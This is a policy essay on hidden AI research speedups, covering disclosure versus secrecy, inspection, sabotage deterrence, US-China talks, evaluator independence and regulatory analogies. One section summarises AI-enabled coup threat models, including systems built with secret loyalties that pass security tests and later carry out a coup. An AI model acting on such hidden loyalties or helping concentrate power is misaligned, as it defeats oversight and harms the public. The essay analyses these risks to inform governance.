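States often have to choose between revealing a secret capability to impress a rival and hiding it to keep it effective. According to *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020), states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it with another and if the adversary would struggle to counter it.

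*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives examples of the United States concealing and revealing its intelligence capabilities. In the 1960s it kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, because the Soviet Union could respond by making them quieter. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. In 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were unlikely to change their whole communications system.

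A state can also reveal what a capability does and hide how it works. In the 1980s the Soviet Union learned that American stealth aircraft were real, while the Pentagon allegedly fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), reviewing the later paper in *Article Review 145*, thinks this kind of partial disclosure is often the best choice, but warns that appearances can mislead even specialists. For example, Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while American ships that hid theirs inside the hull looked weaker but were better.

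Applied to AI research, the theory suggests hiding the method, because a rival could copy it, and being more willing to reveal the size of the speedup. But the case for revealing a speedup is weaker than for a submarine or an aircraft, because a finished weapon can deter a rival as soon as the rival learns of it. A speedup mainly helps A build weapons it doesn't have yet, and B may act before A gets them.

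Secrecy also causes confusion inside a government. Green and Long describe American war games in which players had to trust that secret weapons existed and would work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". If only a few officials knew about a large speedup, the diplomats negotiating with China might not be among them.

### Why inspections can expose too much

Inspection could help prevent miscalculation by letting a state prove that it had no speedup or was keeping a promise to slow down. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse inspection because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also see enough to help its enemies attack it.

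In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Suppose state A gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if state B catches it. B then needs at least a 60% chance of catching A to deter it. If inspectors could reach 60% only by seeing the layout and defenses of every data center, and B could use that knowledge to sabotage them, A would refuse the deal. If inspections revealed only whether A was cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

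Iraq before the 2003 war is a clear case of miscalculation. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programs, but they knew Iraq was good at hiding things and presumed the programs existed. A state that truthfully denied having an AI research speedup could likewise be presumed to have one.

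States have found it easier to limit things they can see from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying, but did not limit armies or aircraft. Britain feared that inspections broad enough to cover them would expose its military weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

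AI research has most of the features that, in Coe and Vaynman's account, make the problem severe. Developers can change methods quickly, use the same chips for customers and research, and keep the records that show a speedup with the methods that produce it. Anthropic is unlikely to open such records to a Chinese inspector, given that it refused to let a British parliamentary committee read METR's full report.

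States could instead limit the size of data centers, which are hard to hide because satellites can see them and they need a great deal of electricity. This would slow progress that depends on more chips, but not a speedup that came from using the same chips better. A state that hopes to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI also has less reason to accept limits than the parties to some nuclear treaties had, according to a War on the Rocks article that applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. Those treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other.

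### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes that states keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others through AI. Expecting sabotage, no state would try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that something like it already exists.

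The threatened responses begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and escalate to physical attacks on data centers. Under the proposal, states would make these steps clear in advance so that a rival doesn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would also build data centers far from cities. One of the main projects the threats are meant to deter is a fully automated cycle in which AI systems design their successors, which would greatly speed up AI research.

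Deterrence by sabotage requires a state to see its rival's progress early enough to act before the rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state can watch for new data centers and large chip purchases, but a breakthrough in methods may need neither.

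Errors can be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival has a dangerous speedup, and spies raise the alarm in 90% of cases with a speedup and 20% of cases without one. After an alarm, the chance of a real speedup is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16), or about 53%. That is just high enough for B to attack in the earlier example, but about 47% of its attacks would hit a rival with no speedup, and it would still miss one in ten real speedups.

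Delay is also a problem, because outsiders who could judge only by released models might need about a year to notice that AI research had doubled in speed. Spies would probably notice sooner, and a state doesn't need an exact figure to recognise an enormous project with thousands of staff. These points are stronger for full automation at a leading company than for a gradual speedup, which gives a rival no obvious moment to act.

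The proposal also gives states reasons both to disclose AI progress and to hide it. If everyone can see that nobody is close to dominance, false alarms become rarer, which benefits all states. But a state with a large speedup has a strong reason to hide it from rivals that have threatened sabotage. A saboteur could also use detailed disclosures to identify the most important data center. Governments that took the threat of sabotage seriously would probably press their companies to publish less about their research.

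### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Donald Trump's second term. *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported the plans, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the talks had taken place by September 24. President Xi Jinping then visited Washington for a summit that ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

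It did produce two commitments, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both governments. One was a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and the other was a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI" because Trump dislikes the usual name, so the difference does not mean the channel covers only superintelligent systems. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

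Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Eight days later neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

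None of these commitments expressly covers the acceleration of AI research. Officials could raise it in the dialogue, since a speedup is a risk or a benefit, but neither government has promised to report one. The rule about military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies improve it. The incident channel is for things that go wrong, so it may not cover a planned speedup.

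The channel could still help in a crisis caused by a speedup. If a Chinese data center failed and Chinese officials suspected American sabotage, they could at least ask before retaliating. They would then have to decide whether to believe the answer, because a guilty government would also deny it. Fearon accepts that statements can be more credible between states that deal with each other often enough to build a reputation for honesty. This is a reason to start by using the channel for small incidents, and Kelly and colleagues also want the two governments to make a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

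## Hidden acceleration as a route to concentrated power

A hidden speedup could also change who holds power inside a country. The worry is that a company, or a few people in it, could gain so much from faster research that nobody could restrain them by the time others found out. The argument has five premises:

1. One developer gets a large AI research speedup before its rivals do.
2. It keeps the models that produce the speedup for its own use.
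3. Outsiders do not notice in time to respond.
4. Meanwhile, the developer's lead in capability grows.
5. A few people can turn that lead into economic, political or military control.

All five premises have to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a 33% chance, while someone who gives each 50% should give them 3%. So people who disagree only moderately about each premise can still disagree widely about how much to worry.

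Two works from 2025 make this argument at length. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines internal deployment, in which a company makes an AI system it built available only to its own staff. It predicts that the most advanced systems will be used this way first, and that a company could thereby gain power without anyone detecting or limiting it.

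### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B, and both progress at the ordinary pace, meaning their pace without help from AI. A then builds a model that quadruples its research speed, and B builds an equally good model three months later. The table shows progress in months at the ordinary pace, counting from the point where A's speedup begins.

| Months since A's speedup began | A's progress | B's progress | A's lead in progress | A's lead in calendar time |
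|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 8 | −1 | 9 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 months | 3 months |
| 6 | 24 | 12 | 12 months | 3 months |

B stays three months behind A, but A now makes a year's worth of ordinary progress in those three months. Once both developers have the speedup, A's lead in progress is its calendar lead multiplied by the speedup. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best models gained about 15 points a year from 2024, so a lead of one year's ordinary progress is nearly twice the roughly 8-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

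METR's 2026 figures for Anthropic imply a speedup of roughly 1.6. At that rate, a three-month calendar lead amounts to less than five months of progress, so the argument concerns speedups well above 1.6.

A's lead also depends on whether the speedup lasts. Suppose A's speedup falls steadily from 4 to 2 over the three months, as A uses up the easy discoveries, and then stays at 2. A is nine months ahead when B's speedup begins, but only six months ahead three months later, because B has its own fast period after A has slowed down. If better models instead raised the speedup to 8 and kept it there, A's lead would reach 24 months.

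### What disclosure at the start would allow

If A announces its speedup on the day it begins, its lead is still only three months, and others have time to act. The next table shows the same calculation for several possible responses.

| What happens | A's lead after three months |
|---|---|
| Nobody else knows, and A uses the model at once | 12 months |
| A waits 14 days before using the model for research | About 10.5 months |
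| B hurries, makes three months' progress in two, and then has the same fourfold speedup | 8 months |
| A government limits A to a speedup of 2 after the first month | 8 months |
| A lets B use the model immediately | 3 months |

B can hurry only if it has effort to spare, and it may neglect safety to save time. A government would have to act within weeks, much faster than evaluators have worked so far. METR published its assessment of Anthropic twelve weeks after starting it. With a fourfold speedup, A would have made about eleven months of progress by then. Evaluators already working inside A could confirm the speedup much sooner, and officials could at least use an early headline figure to decide where to send evaluators.

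A law could make every developer wait three months before using a new model for research. B would have to wait too, so A would still get its twelve-month lead, but three months later. The extra time would help if people used it, for example if companies and hospitals fixed software that the new model could break into.

### Would the best models stay inside?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about whether companies would release models that greatly speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave answers in between. The paper's summary gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for those who expected such models to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments.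 Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and found some participants through recommendations, so the interviews are better evidence of how insiders reason than of how common each view is.

The most common reason for keeping a model internal, given in 12 interviews, was that competitors would use it to speed up their own work. Anthropic acted on a similar concern in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool. Participants in ten interviews mentioned the shortage of chips, since a chip can't serve customers and run research at the same time. One participant thought $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries.

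The need for money is the main reason to release a model, and it also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder argued that developers have to show investors growing revenue and that "holding a model back is expensive". This is a strong argument against a company keeping everything to itself, but a company can satisfy customers without selling its best model. It can train a cheaper model on the best one's answers and sell only that, as another participant expected, while using the best model for its own research.

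### The gap in 2026

Mythos Preview is the best documented example of a gap between internal and released models. By the time Anthropic announced it in April, the company's own staff had used it widely during the later stages of its development, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

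Analysts disagree about how far ahead Mythos Preview was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the jump in its title, but also explains why the jump may be temporary or smaller than it looks. Mythos Preview may have been larger than Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the jump came from extra computing power. Anthropic may also tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own scores compared with independent tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates placed Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, and concludes that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

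Later evidence also suggests a gap of months, since adding Anthropic's unreleased models to METR's analysis raised the estimated acceleration only slightly. But Anthropic chose to discuss its internal models, and a company that discloses less could have a larger gap.

People who rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. If a developer used a closed model internally for three months before releasing it, users of open models would be about seven months behind the developer's staff.

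The gap between companies' internal models and public ones could grow even if companies released models as promptly as before. With a fourfold speedup, a three-month delay before release would leave the public behind by a year of progress at the earlier pace. Toner and colleagues warn that a growing gap would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks and would shift power towards the leading companies.

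### Who would notice in time

Released models reveal a speedup too slowly. With a six-month delay before each release, a fourfold speedup could go unnoticed for about eight months. By then, B in the example has had the same speedup for five months.

Employees would know much sooner than outsiders. At a large company, hundreds of people might see the research accelerate, and some would tell friends or take jobs elsewhere. These leaks mostly reach competitors, and can keep them close behind the leading company while the public and most officials learn nothing. In that case, a few companies gain power together. Leaks become less likely as AI takes over the research, because fewer people need to know the results.

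A company that moves many of its chips from customers to research may have to ration its products or raise prices, which customers would notice. Todd suggests that the price of computing power should rise if algorithms are improving quickly compared with the supply of chips. But ordinary demand for AI also raises prices, and a market price doesn't show which company is accelerating.

Some governments now require reports on internal use. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use a model to develop others. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about models used internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the unclear boundary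 between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" may let a company avoid these duties altogether. Using a model to help design its successor could plausibly count as either.

Quarterly reports are also slow compared with a three-month lead. If A's speedup began just after one report, the next would arrive when A was already twelve months ahead. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report benchmark scores after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. Reporting after major updates is the useful part here, because it could alert a regulator when the speedup starts.

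Companies sometimes let outsiders examine internal models before release. In a pilot in early 2026, all four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about the pace of progress. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, without waiting for product launches. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, so it was hard to tell from the public report whether one of them was pulling ahead.

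### Close rivals and scarce chips

Close competition limits the lead more reliably than leaks do. If B is two weeks behind instead of three months, a fourfold speedup gives A a lead of only two months of progress. The leading developers have often been close. Between 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were each at times more than five months behind the trend of the best models on Epoch AI's index, and at other times within about a month of it. No company held a lasting lead, although the comparison covers only released models.

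Close rivals do little to limit the leader's power if they depend on the leader. Company B might be only two weeks behind company A because it can rent A's model or hire A's staff. A could then widen the gap by withdrawing access when its research starts to speed up. Anthropic, for example, has withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude.

Limited chips make a fourfold speedup in AI progress hard to reach. In Redwood Research's model, staff would have to work about 22 times as fast to achieve it with the same chips. That figure is very uncertain, and ranges from about 11 to nearly 300 with other exponents that Redwood considers somewhat plausible. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12 times.

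Keeping models internal would ease the shortage. If A doubled the computing power for its experiments by taking chips from customers, staff would need to work only about 13 times as fast. A would lose the revenue from those chips, and a company with Anthropic's purchase commitments could hardly afford that for long. But in the example A needs only three months, and investors who knew about the speedup might be willing to cover the loss. A company that hid the speedup from investors would find it harder to explain the missing revenue.

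### From a lead to control

Six of the people Field and colleagues interviewed brought up the concentration of power. One former employee of a leading AI company feared that the first developer to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. But even a permanent lead in AI is not the same as control over a country, so the last premise requires an explanation of how someone could use that lead to gain control.

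A coup usually needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- A political or military leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader.
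- The people who build an AI system could make it secretly loyal to them, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- A few people could have sole access to AI with superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers.

Hiding a speedup contributes most to the danger of sole access. If other companies and the government know about A's progress early, they can demand access to its models or build defenses. Disclosure does less to reduce the other two dangers. A company with no lead could build secret loyalties into its products, and a published speedup figure would not reveal them. A president could replace soldiers with AI systems that several companies sell openly.

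Sole access to a model that is a year ahead would still leave a company far from power. The model would not give it factories, soldiers or votes, and a government could cut off a data center's electricity or arrest the company's executives. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that if a company kept such models to itself, the FBI "would raid them". People trying to seize power this way would need to act before officials understood what was happening, or win some of those officials over. They would also need AI capable enough to replace the people who refused to help, and no evidence from 2026 shows that a year's lead would provide that.

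A company could also gain power slowly and legally. It could use its best models to enter one industry after another, spend the profits on more chips, and become a supplier that the government can't replace. Citizens might find it hard to object to any single step, especially if they relied on the company's AI to understand the news. This would take years, and the company could hardly hide its speedup for that long. Secrecy would matter mainly at the start, when rivals could still catch up and lawmakers could still set conditions.

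A careful developer could instead use a large lead to pause for safety, the option Bostrom wants to preserve. People who value that option have to trust the developer not to use the lead for its own benefit, and they can't judge how much trust this requires without knowing how large the lead is.

### If only the government knows

A developer could tell only the government about its speedup. Officials could then restrain the company, but they could also take over its advantage. They might demand exclusive use of the best models, classify the speedup so that legislators and judges never hear of it, and use the models against political opponents. The government already has an army and a police force, so it would start closer to concentrated power than a company would.

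Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar take the risk of a coup by a head of government as seriously as one by a company, because heads of government are best placed to replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems. Their report therefore recommends that developers share their most capable systems with several institutions. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier and adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI.

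The same reasoning supports telling several public bodies about a speedup. Suppose a developer reports to a security agency, a legislative committee and an independent regulator, and each has a 30% chance of helping to abuse the information or staying silent while others do. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three would do so is only 2.7%, compared with 30% for one agency alone. But telling more bodies also increases the risk of leaks. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak rises from 5% with one body to 14% with three.

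The chances would not be independent if one party controlled all three bodies, or if the security agency could order the other two to keep quiet. A legislative committee with opposition members is harder to control than another office that answers to the president. Publishing the headline figure would be a further safeguard, because officials could not then deny that the speedup existed. The company could still keep its method secret.

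## Which reasons for secrecy apply to a narrow audience

A developer that fears its rivals has a reason not to publish supporting evidence, but that reason may not justify withholding the evidence from an evaluator or a parliamentary committee. The developer can also publish only the headline figure, or publish it late. The table gives a rating for each reason for secrecy under four options, none of which involves publishing the method. The ratings are for a well-known developer with a moderate speedup.

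| Reason for secrecy | Headline figure published now | Headline figure published after some months | Supporting evidence shown to an evaluator in confidence | Supporting evidence shown to a government or legislature in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would speed up | Weak if they already race at full speed | Mostly gone | Applies to what the evaluator publishes | Applies only if someone leaks it |
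| Investors would reprice the shares or sue | Applies | Applies, with an added risk of insider trading | Applies to what the evaluator publishes | Applies only if someone leaks it |
| Regulators would impose duties | Applies | Applies later | Applies in part | Applies most strongly |
| Spies would learn something | Weak | Weaker | Applies | Applies |
| A government wants the information classified | Applies only if officials ask or pass a new law | The same, but officials have time to object | Applies unless the evaluator has clearance | Applies to foreign governments and uncleared legislators |

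### Publishing late

Delaying publication prevents pursuit if the delay lasts until rivals have built equally good research tools. In the earlier example, developer B was three months behind developer A, so B could make little use of a figure published after three months. But with a fourfold speedup, A's lead would have grown to a year of progress by then, and the public would have missed the period when it could most easily respond. With a speedup of 1.6, roughly what METR's figures for Anthropic imply, the lead would have grown to only about five months. A delay is therefore a reasonable compromise for a moderate speedup but not for a very large one.

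How a company's internal models are related to its public ones is also sensitive. Charnock and colleagues propose telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

Delay helps less with investors. A wrong figure can still lead to a lawsuit when published late, and until then staff know something that may move the share price. The company would have to stop them from trading its shares, as listed companies already do before they report earnings.

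### What an evaluator's conclusions reveal

An evaluator adds to public knowledge only if it publishes, but its published conclusions can influence rivals and investors more than the company's own claims, because they are more credible. Rivals learned less from Anthropic's statement that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2" than from METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled. Fear of pursuit is therefore still a reason to refuse an evaluator, but it applies to a few sentences of the conclusions, not to the evidence behind them.

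An evaluator can't impose duties on a company either, but it can say publicly that the company may have crossed a threshold, as METR did in November. It can also find mistakes. For the review of Anthropic's February risk report, the company gave METR some results of its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, the questions in its staff survey and details of its follow-up with participants. METR then pointed out publicly that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

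### What a government or legislature could do with the evidence

Officials and legislators don't train AI models, so fear of pursuit by rivals is a reason to keep evidence from them only if they might pass it on. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Legislators have more freedom to disclose what they receive. A House of Commons committee generally decides for itself whether to publish evidence, and members of Parliament can't be sued for what they say in its proceedings. In 1971 the American senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him. Anthropic could cite this risk of disclosure in answer to the British committee's request for a confidential copy of METR's report, and it is a better argument than fear of rivals alone.

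Companies fear new duties most when the recipient of their evidence can impose them. Charnock and colleagues note that a confidential report limits public embarrassment but can't stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate. The public has little reason to accept this fear as grounds for secrecy, since regulators need accurate evidence to do their job. A company might reasonably worry that officials would misread the evidence, because METR itself found much of it open to several interpretations, but that is a reason to have an expert explain the evidence to them rather than to withhold it.

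If officials classified their own analysis of the evidence, the company might also be unable to quote the government's conclusions, even favorable ones.

### What the company and the public each need

Before it shares supporting evidence, a developer needs to know that the recipient can keep it safe, won't use it commercially and won't pass it on. METR (2026) describes such precautions. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives unreleased models animal codenames, and only the researchers evaluating such a model can see its answers. It trains new staff by asking them awkward questions, and warns them that even denying that they have access to a model can reveal something. It also tells them not to bet in public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge about.

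Every additional recipient is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models from a researcher's badly secured app and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to advanced models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, a flaw in a METR website made some sensitive model outputs accessible in principle. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes nobody took the outputs. As far as METR knows, neither incident exposed its most sensitive category of data, which includes information about how companies train their models.

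METR works with several competing developers, so a breach could expose them all. Suppose five developers each use a different evaluator, and each evaluator has an independent 5% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance of at least one breach is 23%, but a breach usually exposes only one developer. If all five share an evaluator with the same 5% risk, a breach is less likely but can expose all five. The shared evaluator is also more attractive to thieves, so its risk is probably above 5%. Keeping each developer's data separate reduces the damage from a breach.

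The public needs the recipient to be independent and free to say that something is missing. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto publication of their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Redactions could remove much of the substance from a report that the company can't block, so METR's right to tell readers when its findings depend on redacted evidence is important.

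The two sets of conditions conflict in places. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should not make sweeping remarks about AI companies, such as that none is close to managing a certain task, unless they are speaking for METR officially. A careless remark could reveal what an unreleased model can do. The public might want exactly this information, but has to rely on METR's official statements.

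Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, which supports its independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke its access. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

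METR's public criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that friendship hasn't kept METR quiet. It is harder to rule out that the risk of losing access influences METR, because its criticism so far has done Anthropic little harm. An evaluator might behave differently if its conclusion could stop a share sale or halt a training run. Amodei has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to supervisors working inside banks, but an AI company, unlike a bank, can remove them.

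### Inspectors, bank supervisors and drug regulators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with confidential inspection. Its statute forbids staff from revealing industrial secrets, and a country can restrict what inspectors see at sensitive sites as long as the inspectors can still do their work. Each year the agency publishes its conclusions about whether countries have kept nuclear material in peaceful use, but not the detailed data behind them. This is close to publishing a headline figure and showing the evidence only to an evaluator.

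The IAEA's restricted reports on Iran have often reached journalists within hours of going to member governments. Most of the damage from such leaks is political, because the reports contain conclusions, not designs. UNSCOM, a separate United Nations team that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, was involved in a worse breach. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the team's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. An AI evaluator that secretly helped an intelligence agency could lose access to foreign developers just as quickly.

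Honest inspectors can also miss the most important information. Before 1991 the IAEA failed to discover Iraq's secret weapons program, largely because it inspected the sites and material that Iraq had declared. METR could ask Anthropic for more than the company first offered, but Anthropic could decline.

Bank supervision has a mixed record of keeping information confidential. American supervisors see a bank's internal records, and the law generally forbids the bank from publishing the rating they give it. In 2014 a Goldman Sachs employee who had been an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York obtained confidential documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York's banking regulator and later about $36 million to the Federal Reserve. An AI developer's confidential information could leak in the same way if a rival hired an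 evaluator's staff.

Bank supervisors can also become too deferential. A confidential 2009 review for the New York Fed found that its staff were reluctant to challenge banks. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed assigned to Goldman and fired in 2012, later released recordings that seemed to show the same reluctance. The New York Fed rejected her allegations. Permanent access and legal power evidently don't guarantee independence, so giving METR both would answer only part of Gyges's criticism.

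The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives full data from drug trials, including trade secrets it may not publish. One of its chemists, Cheng Yi Liang, made more than $3.7 million by trading shares on confidential information about drug approvals, and pleaded guilty in 2011. Anyone who learns how much AI speeds up a publicly traded developer's research before investors do would have a similar opportunity. Drug companies' fees also pay for much of the FDA's work on new drugs, which critics say leads to regulatory capture. Evaluators funded by donations avoid this problem, but they have less money for staff.

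### If officials know and the public does not

A confidential channel may replace public knowledge instead of adding to it. In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with the FDA's own reviews and found that the public record was misleading even though the regulator had the evidence. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared in a journal and 11 appeared in a form that suggested success. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

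The same thing can happen in Ding's model of safety warnings, where a confidential channel otherwise reduces racing. In the earlier example, a public warning was worth only 0.2 more to laboratory A than a confidential one. If laboratory B always accelerated after a public warning, taking it as proof that A was advanced, A would lose at least 1 by warning publicly. All laboratories would then report confidentially, and the public would hear nothing. Ding suggests combining voluntary public warnings with compulsory confidential records, so that an oversight body could see what laboratories had left out.

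*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), likewise treats independent checking as an addition to public information, under the motto "trust but verify". The main counterargument, from Charnock and colleagues, is that companies may avoid looking for unflattering findings about their own practices if they have to publish them, and that a confidential review can make them more candid. This is a good reason to keep some evidence private, but a weak reason to withhold the headline figure, which a company can publish without describing any failure.

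Delayed publication can reduce the conflict. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency began publishing companies' trial reports after deciding whether to approve a drug, with commercially confidential passages removed. Drug companies have continued to seek approval in Europe, but they have patents, which let them profit from a drug after its details are public. An AI developer has no comparable protection for most of its research methods, so it has more to lose from publishing the evidence.

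Officials who receive information in confidence may also find it hard to act on. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, which depositors could not see. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Publishing the warnings might have caused a run on the bank, much as publishing a speedup might start a race. But secrecy also removed public pressure that could have made the bank or its supervisors act sooner.

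A government that learned in confidence of a fourfold speedup would face a similar difficulty. If it limited the developer's use of chips without explaining why, the developer's customers and political allies could call the order arbitrary. If officials were free to publish their conclusion, they could explain the order without revealing the evidence. The IAEA's board did this in 2006, when it reported Iran to the UN Security Council while keeping much of the inspectors' data confidential.
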